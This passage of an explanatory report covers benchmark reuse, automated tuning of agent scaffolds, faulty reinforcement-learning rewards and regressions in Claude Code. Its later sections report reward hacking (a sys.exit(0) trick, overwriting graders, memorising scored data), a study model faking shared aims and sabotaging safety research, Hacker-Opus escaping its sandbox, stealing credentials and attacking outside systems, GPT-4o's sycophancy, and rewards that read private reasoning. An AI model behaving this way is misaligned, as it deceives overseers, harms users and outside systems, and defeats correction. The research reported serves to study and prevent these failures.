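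This greatly reduces the worst-case error. With k submissions and n test examples, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √(k/n), while the Ladder's grows no faster than about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On 4,000 examples, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first bound by ten but raises the second by only about 13%. A practical version of the Ladder sets its own margin based on how much the new entry and the previous best differ across examples, so it works roughly like a paired test.

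Most people don't attack leaderboards, and Blum and Hardt found that reusing the test data did little harm in a real competition. When they reran the 1,785 valid submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through the Ladder, the rankings barely changed. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, whereas overfitting would have produced the opposite. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their old one already follow the Ladder's rule.

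Agent developers usually see more than scores, though, because they also read transcripts of failed trials. A single transcript can reveal a task's wording, its files and sometimes what the grader checks for. The Ladder doesn't protect against this. Once a team starts fixing failures it has read about in its held-out set, it is using that set for development.

### Why rankings may outlast scores

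Hardt has since written a book about benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his current view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers reused public test sets in ways that went against statistical theory, and the field progressed anyway.

The explanation in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that rankings carry over to new data much better than absolute scores do. For years, researchers tested image-recognition models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, before moving to the much larger ImageNet. Models rank in largely the same order on both. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise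 as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes benchmarks that point towards better systems from those that certify how good a system is. Hill-climbing mostly requires the first kind. If a benchmark scores every version five points too high, a team can still use it to choose which version to keep.

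The ImageNet results offer hill-climbers only limited reassurance, however, because a ranking can be reliable when gaps are large and close to random when they are small. The designs in those comparisons often differed substantially, whereas a team tuning an agent compares versions that may differ by one sentence in a prompt.

Hardt doesn't extend the finding to language-model benchmarks. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, so one model may have been trained on more test-like material than another. He suggests training every model on the same task data before comparing them.

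Adding weak models to popular benchmarks can also change the order of the leaders, Hardt reports, because these benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's position across two tasks. Model A beats model B on the first and B beats A on the second, so they tie. If a weaker model C enters and finishes between them on the first task and last on the second, B's average position falls and A takes the lead, though neither A nor B has changed.

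### When software does the climbing

Automated hill-climbing uses an AI system to propose changes, test them and decide what to try next. It can make far more comparisons than a person would, so there are more chances for a score to rise through luck or overfitting. The best evidence that the gains are real is improvement on tasks and models that the system did not use during the search.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) report several such tests of their system, in which Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the scaffold around a fixed model. In one trial, Claude Code wrote 40 scaffolds for classifying text such as legal cases and descriptions of symptoms. The selected scaffold scored 48.6% on held-out examples, 7.7 points more than the best human-designed scaffold. The gain came from two of the three datasets, with a slight loss on the third.

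Most of the improvement came from letting the agent read transcripts of earlier attempts. The best scaffold scored 56.7% on the search examples when the agent could read the transcripts and 41.3% when it saw only code and scores. So transcripts make the search much more effective, even though they also make overfitting easier. The best scaffold's score fell to 48.6% on held-out examples. We would expect some drop because the scaffold was selected for its score on the search examples, but the held-out examples may also have been harder.

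The scaffold also had the highest average score, 73.1%, on nine datasets not used in the search, but its lead over the same human-designed scaffold shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9.

For mathematics, the agent developed a way to look up similar solved problems. Lee and colleagues chose the best version using one model and tested it on 200 new olympiad-level problems. Average accuracy across five models was 4.7 points higher than with no lookup, and it rose for each of the four models not used to choose the version. But an ordinary keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so the agent's method added only 1.3.

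Lee and colleagues searched for a better scaffold and measured the result on the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. They argue that holding out tasks from such a small benchmark would have weakened the search, and they checked the scaffold's code for text copied from particular tasks. With Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for one of the search's starting scaffolds. That is a difference of one or two tasks, and picking the highest-scoring scaffold could easily produce it without any real improvement.

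In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold over 80 rounds. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, and that agent read records of its failures, proposed a feature and added it to its code. The archive kept low-scoring agents as long as they could still edit code, which helps the search escape local peaks. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

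| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
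| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Polyglot is a set of coding exercises in several programming languages. The original agent scored almost the same on the 50 search tasks as on the full benchmark, so the search tasks weren't unusually easy for it. The improved agent scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the search tasks. Since the full benchmark includes the search tasks, its score on the remaining tasks must have been lower still. About a third of the apparent gain was specific to the search tasks.

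The rest of the gain seems real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored twice as high on Polyglot as the original agent, although its search never used Polyglot, and it nearly matched the agent developed on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The improvements included an editing tool that could change part of a file instead of replacing all of it, which should help with almost any coding task.

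LangChain, which makes software for building agents, used both automation and human judgement to improve its own agent. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, describes how AI agents analysed failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and suggested fixes. The score rose from 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. That is about 12 more tasks out of 89, a much larger gain than luck would produce if someone tried 20 useless changes and kept the best-scoring one.

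Some of the fixes suit this benchmark better than ordinary work. The scaffold warns the agent when time is running out, though Trivedy notes that real coding seldom has strict time limits. The agent ran out of time when it used the highest reasoning setting throughout, so it scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% one setting lower. Other fixes, such as a reminder to check the work against the task before finishing, should be useful more widely.

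Trivedy reports no results on other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the scaffold, but he gives no score for that model with the original scaffold, so it is unclear how much of the gain transferred.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch applies the same approach to training. An agent may edit only the script that trains a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts validation text. The agent keeps an edit if the result beats the best so far, and otherwise restores the previous version. This is like the Ladder's rule with no margin, except that the agent sees every result.

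According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Karpathy's run of 700 experiments over 48 hours found 20 genuine improvements, which together gave an 11% speedup. The article mentions no tests on other data or larger models.

In a similar project, one improvement did not carry over to a larger model and a new dataset. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an image-recognition model on CIFAR-10, then moved to a model about four times as large on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Turning off mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, had gained 0.68 points on the first dataset, but turning it on gained 0.77 points on the second. The agent had kept its old settings and rechecked them only when a person prompted it to.

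Held-out data can show when an agent has fitted a prompt too closely to its training problems. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent added advice to a prompt for competition mathematics, and accuracy on its training problems rose from 60% to 66.7%. On validation problems the new prompt scored 50.2%, slightly below the original's 51.1%, so the agent switched to removing advice. It finally chose a prompt it had not validated, which scored 52.0% on 150 test problems, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The paper attributes this result to the agent's understanding of what generalises, but the difference amounts to four problems and could easily be luck.

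An agent may also memorise the answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents started from a blank program and developed software to detect and divide up passages in Quran recitation data. All 12 runs produced programs that beat the blank one on held-out data. But one of two leading agents also memorised the rows that determined its score, while the other avoided narrow fixes even when this meant a lower score. A developer who compared only the search scores would have favoured the agent that memorised.

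### An experiment the agent did not specify

The O'Reilly article is mainly a developer's account of running autoresearch overnight on a rented computer. The agent ran 40 experiments, of which nine produced changes it kept, 28 produced changes it discarded, and three crashed. It reduced validation loss, a measure of prediction error, by 5.9% and memory use from 44 GB to 17 GB. Then progress stopped, and experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping.

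In the logs, the developer found that a linter had been editing the training script. A linter is a program that checks code for errors and untidy style, and some linters also rewrite it. This one changed a setting called SCALAR_LR, a learning rate, from 0.5 to 0.3. The learning rate controls how much the model's weights change at each training step. The sequence was:

1. The agent set the learning rate to 0.5, made its other edits and saved the script.
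2. The linter changed 0.5 to 0.3.
3. The computer trained a model with the altered script and returned a valid score.
4. The agent recorded the score as the result of the script it had written.

The agent didn't notice because it checked its edit history instead of the file that ran. Every score was accurate, but for an experiment the agent had not specified. If it tested a smaller batch size, for example, it measured that batch size at a learning rate of 0.3 and recorded the result for 0.5. The best batch size can depend on the learning rate, so the agent may have discarded changes that would have worked at 0.5 and kept others that would not.

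The developer estimates that this wasted about four hours of computing. The developer doesn't explain why a linter would change a number, which linters don't normally do. The plateau could also have come from the agent running out of good ideas. The developer proposes checking before each experiment that the file hasn't changed since the agent saved it, and says this takes three lines of code.

### Optimisation instability

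An automated search can also make a system worse as it runs. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital. Their system, Pythia, rewrites a prompt that asks a language model whether a doctor's note mentions a symptom. They used Llama 3.1 70B and 400 clinician-labelled notes, 200 for development and 200 for validation.

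Pythia started with only the name of the symptom and ran for seven rounds. In each round it measured sensitivity, the share of true cases it found, and specificity, the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly ruled out. It then worked on whichever had not reached its target. One agent explained the errors and another rewrote the prompt to avoid them. A stricter prompt raised specificity but lowered sensitivity, and a looser one did the reverse, so the system could alternate between stricter and looser prompts.

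The swings were largest for brain fog, a symptom of long COVID that appeared in 3% of the notes. Sensitivity on the validation notes varied between 0 and 1. In rounds 3 and 6 the prompt found no cases at all, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97%, because nearly every note was a true negative. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, exposes this failure:

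| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 | Best F1 in any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |

One of two remedies Cagan and colleagues tried was a guiding agent that told the system to change direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this raised the best development F1 to 0.47, but the validation F1 was 0. It did less harm for chest pain, where validation F1 was 0.64, and none for shortness of breath, where it was 0.75.

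A selector agent instead let all seven rounds finish and chose the prompt with the best development F1. It picked round 1 for every symptom, which avoided the later collapses but meant that the other six rounds contributed nothing to the final prompts. For brain fog, the selected prompt had more than four times the F1 of an expert-compiled keyword list, but that list was a weak baseline because it marked every note as positive.

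The brain fog results depend on very few patients. The keyword list's F1 of 0.058 implies that only six of the 200 validation notes were positive, so each missed case lowers sensitivity by 17 points. If the development notes had about as few positives, a prompt could raise its score on them by fitting the wording of one note.

The results don't support the paper's claim that the decline was worse for rarer symptoms. From the first round to the last, F1 fell by 64% for brain fog, 17% for chest pain and 45% for shortness of breath, the most common of the three. If the researchers had stopped one round earlier, F1 for shortness of breath would have shown a slight improvement.

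Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's summary for a wider audience, advises developers to let such a process run and then pick the best result. That choice is unreliable with so few positive cases. For brain fog, selecting by results on the development notes favored round 1, but round 2 did considerably better on the validation notes.

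## What happens when a faulty score is used as a training reward?

Pythia's bad prompts did no lasting harm, because the researchers could go back to the prompt from round 1. Reinforcement learning is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights. A grading error can then affect the model's behavior in conversations unrelated to that grader.

One common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A training step works roughly like this:

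1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, for example eight.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

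Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. With an accurate grader, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the grader rejects one of the correct attempts, the accepted one's advantage rises to 2.65, while the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong attempts. Training then makes the rejected correct answer less likely. If the grader rejects both, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

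### Errors that strike at random

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, b the chance that the grader rejects a correct attempt, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The expected reward is then:

expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The a at the start is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The remaining term is p(1 − a − b). If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, raising the model's accuracy by 10 points raises its expected reward by 6 points. As long as a + b is below 1, correct answers still earn more on average, so training favours them, though with a weaker signal. If a + b equals 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is above 1, training favours wrong answers.

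*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, reports that experiments broadly agree with the formula. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, so that 1 − a − b was only 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards were reversed on half of the questions, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

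The formula leaves out some factors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed. The type of error also matters. In a code-generation experiment with two sets of errors that both made 1 − a − b equal to 0.3, the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Slower learning can also become a permanent loss, since developers stop training when the budget runs out. Many developers penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a weak reward may not overcome that penalty. In a study with both constraints, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates.

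### Errors that depend on the answer

A model can't exploit random errors, because nothing it writes changes the odds. The situation is different if the grader treats some kinds of answer better than others. Suppose a coding task has overly strict tests that honest, correct solutions pass only 70% of the time, and that a shortcut which doesn't solve the problem passes 90% of the time. If h is the share of honest solutions and the rest are shortcuts, then:

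expected reward = 0.7h + 0.9(1 − h) = 0.9 − 0.2h

The reward is now highest when h is zero, so successful training would produce a model that never solves the task.

A simplified model of training shows how this could look to a developer. Each step multiplies the probability of each approach by e^(0.1 × its expected reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If shortcuts start at 1%, they take about 230 steps to reach 50% and another 230 to reach 99%. Over those 460 steps, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while the share of real solutions falls from 99% to 1%. An audit at the start would have found many false negatives and hardly any false positives.

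Making the tests fairer could solve this problem even if the shortcut stayed open. If honest solutions passed 95% of the time, they would earn more reward than the shortcut. But that works only if the model can solve the task. A model has the most to gain from cheating on hard tasks, because its honest attempts often fail. If half of them are wrong, they earn an average of 0.5 even from a perfect grader, and the shortcut still earns more reward.

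Gupta and Joshi trained a model on arithmetic problems using graders with planted flaws. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound grader. When the grader accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the accepted word brought and how often the model produced it before training, since training can't reinforce something a model never does.

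Models also find flaws that nobody planted. In another experiment in the survey, the grader was a language model that sometimes accepted a reply just because it opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the replies consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different language model as the grader, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed. In most of those, the model ended up submitting empty replies, which the grader accepted.

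False positives don't always lead to this. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accept some wrong programs. In one study, these tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged, and the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps. The model had apparently not found a reliable way to write wrong code that passed. Low-coverage tests in coding benchmarks would therefore inflate the training reward, but would not necessarily ruin a model trained on them.

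### Correct answers that earn nothing

Graders that use fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with a key usually make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that the widely used grader Prime Verifier had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. The main causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as writing an interval instead of an inequality.

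The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, which is different from b, the share of correct answers that the grader rejected. The model had produced about a million answers in total. If the grader accepted most of the others, b was only about 10%.

The errors were more common in training, where Xu and colleagues used 5,000 harder problems. On average, up to 20% of attempts were false negatives. Early in training, the grader marked all eight attempts wrong on half of the problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. So the model being trained had solved about 15% of the problems at least once but learned nothing from those successes.

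Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier rejected. This added 6% to the training time. They trained two models with and without it, on problems prone to false negatives:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
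| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain was on HardVerify-Math, a set of problems Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The benefit would probably have been smaller if the models had been trained on ordinary problems, which cause fewer false negatives. But Xu and colleagues graded the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which would have missed any improvement in answers it can't read.

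A model may also learn to avoid false negatives in ways that have side effects for users. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the grader rejected answers in English. Reward errors can damage abilities outside the training task. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B's score on school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### Why random rewards raised some models' scores

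If a coin toss decides each reward, a and b are both 0.5 and the model should learn nothing about correctness. But in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

One possible reason is clipping, a rule that limits how far a single training step can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word), often to 20% of its old value. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, explain how this could favour text that the model already prefers. A token with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60%. A token at 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the limit, which is impossible, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random pushes up and down therefore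 don't cancel out, and likely tokens tend to become more likely.

For Qwen on MATH-500, the likely text may be a memorised answer. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
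| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the last 40% of the question.

The starting score also understated the Qwen model's ability, because researchers had tested the model with a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. The model had not been trained on conversations in this format and did much worse with the template than without it. Wu and colleagues found that most of the apparent gain from training with random rewards only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the template.

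To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable changes, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's performance. These results support their explanation but don't isolate memorisation, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. The correct reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for close answers, so it carried more information than a pass-or-fail reward.

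*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to stored answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination in the Qwen-Math models cannot explain. They also calculate that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything by itself, although it makes the model's replies less varied.

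How far a model's training has progressed may matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested versions of a model saved at different points in training. Early versions barely improved with either correct or random rewards, and later ones improved with correct rewards. Some versions from mid-training, a stage after the main pre-training, also reached high accuracy with random rewards.

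Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any gain must come from something the model had already learned. A team that tries a new reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gains 20 points on MATH-500 may still have a useless reward. The team could check by training a second copy with random rewards and comparing the gains.

The problem affects much of the research on reward errors, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. The experiment with 40% of rewards reversed is one example, but memorisation probably doesn't explain its result, because the same model learned nothing when half of the rewards were reversed.

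### Rewards that changed OpenAI's models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

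OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
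|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Both signals measure what they did before, but with the new weights the model earns more by flattering people.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model did well on most internal tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

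The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly, the reward and the test both favour it. OpenAI gave less weight to the testers' unease, the only evidence that didn't depend on a score.

A much less serious case took longer to trace. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Replies using that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other replies.

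OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. The company had wanted playful language but had unknowingly rewarded a particular kind of metaphor.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins grew at nearly the same relative rate when it wasn't using that personality. The habit could also spread to later models and outlast the reward, because developers often train a new model on text from an earlier one. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5.

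### Reward code that read private reasoning

A reward can also go wrong because the grader has access to something it shouldn't. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or harmful plans. If the reward depends on this reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out the thoughts developers most need to see.

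In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to this reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which score how good a reply looks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

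Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models, but considers an effect on their ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it plausible. Measuring the effect would probably require training a similar model without the error and comparing the two.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for letting this happen more than once. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading the reasoning, and Redwood doesn't consider these errors typical of the company's safety work.

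### How training environments teach cheating

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. Coding environments are especially vulnerable because the model's own program runs alongside the grader. In one known trick, the model puts the Python command `sys.exit(0)` in its solution. This command stops the program and reports that it finished normally, which can happen before the tests have run. A poorly built grader counts the normal exit as a pass, and training then makes the model more likely to use the trick again.

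Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite the code that graded them. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. In another study, two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers also trained six models on example transcripts, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Stray material in training transcripts, such as the grader's actions in HAL's archived records, could therefore matter even if it is rare, though HAL's records have not been tested this way.

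Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, through either extra training documents or its prompt. They then trained it in real coding environments from Claude Sonnet 3.7's training where those methods worked.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do things they had not trained it to do. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims in half of its responses on one test. When it worked as a coding agent on safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

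Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting all worked better. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but it is less likely to become harmful in other ways, probably because it no longer learns to associate reward with breaking rules.

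This study shows what reward hacking can do, but not how often it happens in normal development, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and taught the model about the tricks. In 2026, Anthropic researchers came closer to a real training run by training a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to find an answer key. The same model before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

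Hacker-Opus misbehaved more selectively than the model in the earlier study. It did so when there was a grader to satisfy or a reward to gain, and otherwise appeared aligned with its developers' intentions. The researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. This selectivity makes the problem harder to detect, since ordinary tests of a model's behaviour may not include an obvious grader.

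The researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking could have contributed to real incidents in which AI agents attacked systems without permission. After one such incident, Anthropic examined the training of Claude Mythos 5, a released model, and could not identify a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning. Hacker-Opus shows that cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

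Developers also can't yet keep such environments out of training entirely. Anthropic screened the environments for Claude Mythos Preview and fixed some of them, but it acknowledges finding others only after the model had trained on them. It believes it reduced but did not eliminate the direct effects of reward hacking.

### Repairing a model after faulty training

The simplest repair is to restore an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, after changing the model's instructions to reduce its sycophancy. The full rollback took about 24 hours. A rollback removes any real improvements that came with the faulty reward, and it works only if the developer has a version from before the problem began.

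OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged the goblin references and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The company therefore added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning creatures, which suppresses the habit without changing the weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the references back.

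Developers can also fix the grader and continue training, but this may work poorly once a model has almost stopped making honest attempts. Suppose 1% of its attempts are still honest and correct, and the repaired grader rejects all the rest. A group of eight attempts then has a 92% chance of containing no honest, correct ones. In that case every attempt gets a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Repairing the grader earlier avoids this because honest solutions are still common enough to reinforce.

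In an experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers alternated a flawed grader with an accurate one. Using the accurate grader at every tenth step helped models that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a complete collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models kept using the trick they had learned, which was to produce the phrase that triggered the flaw.

Making the grader more robust has worked in some cases. After researchers trained a language-model grader to reject the phrases that had fooled it, average false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the improved grader 9% to 31% of the time. Another approach reduced the reward when Phi-4-mini's internal activity resembled known shortcuts. The model's rate of cheating fell from 99.9% to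 24.9%, but its success rate rose from 1.2% to only 12.0%.

Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, and each used one task or a few models. Evidence from commercial models is even more limited. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with added environments that penalise behaviour such as gaining unauthorised access or deleting files to get around an obstacle. In its later investigation of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had declined across its released models over time. It suspects better training environments are the reason, but the decline alone doesn't show which change caused it.

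## How can a deployed agent get worse when its model has not changed?

Developers also change an agent's scaffold and serving layer, usually far more often than they release a new model, and a mistake in either can make the agent perform worse while the weights stay the same. This happened to Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the product. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

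### Three changes to Claude Code

Each change had a measurable aim, and each made the agent worse at coding:

| Shipped | Change | Aim | Models affected | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April |
| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Cheaper and faster resumption | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
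| 16 April | Word limits in the system prompt | Shorter output | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

The first two overlapped for 12 days, and from 10 to 16 April none of the three was active. They also affected different groups of users, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

The first change was to the effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts. On high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and it used many tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic accepted that trade-off, made medium the default, and told users in a dialog box.

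Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. It restored the higher default after more customers said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks. Its tests had correctly shown a small loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much that loss mattered to users. The loss may also have been large on the hardest tasks while small on average, though Anthropic does not break down its results by difficulty.

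Anthropic also introduced the word limits deliberately, but did not know that they would do any harm. Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. Claude Code sends standing instructions, called the system prompt, with every request. Before releasing Opus 4.7, the team added a line to this prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. A model can use the text between tool calls to work through a problem, so the limit may have cut useful reasoning as well as unnecessary text.

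Only the second change involved a coding error.

### The caching error, turn by turn

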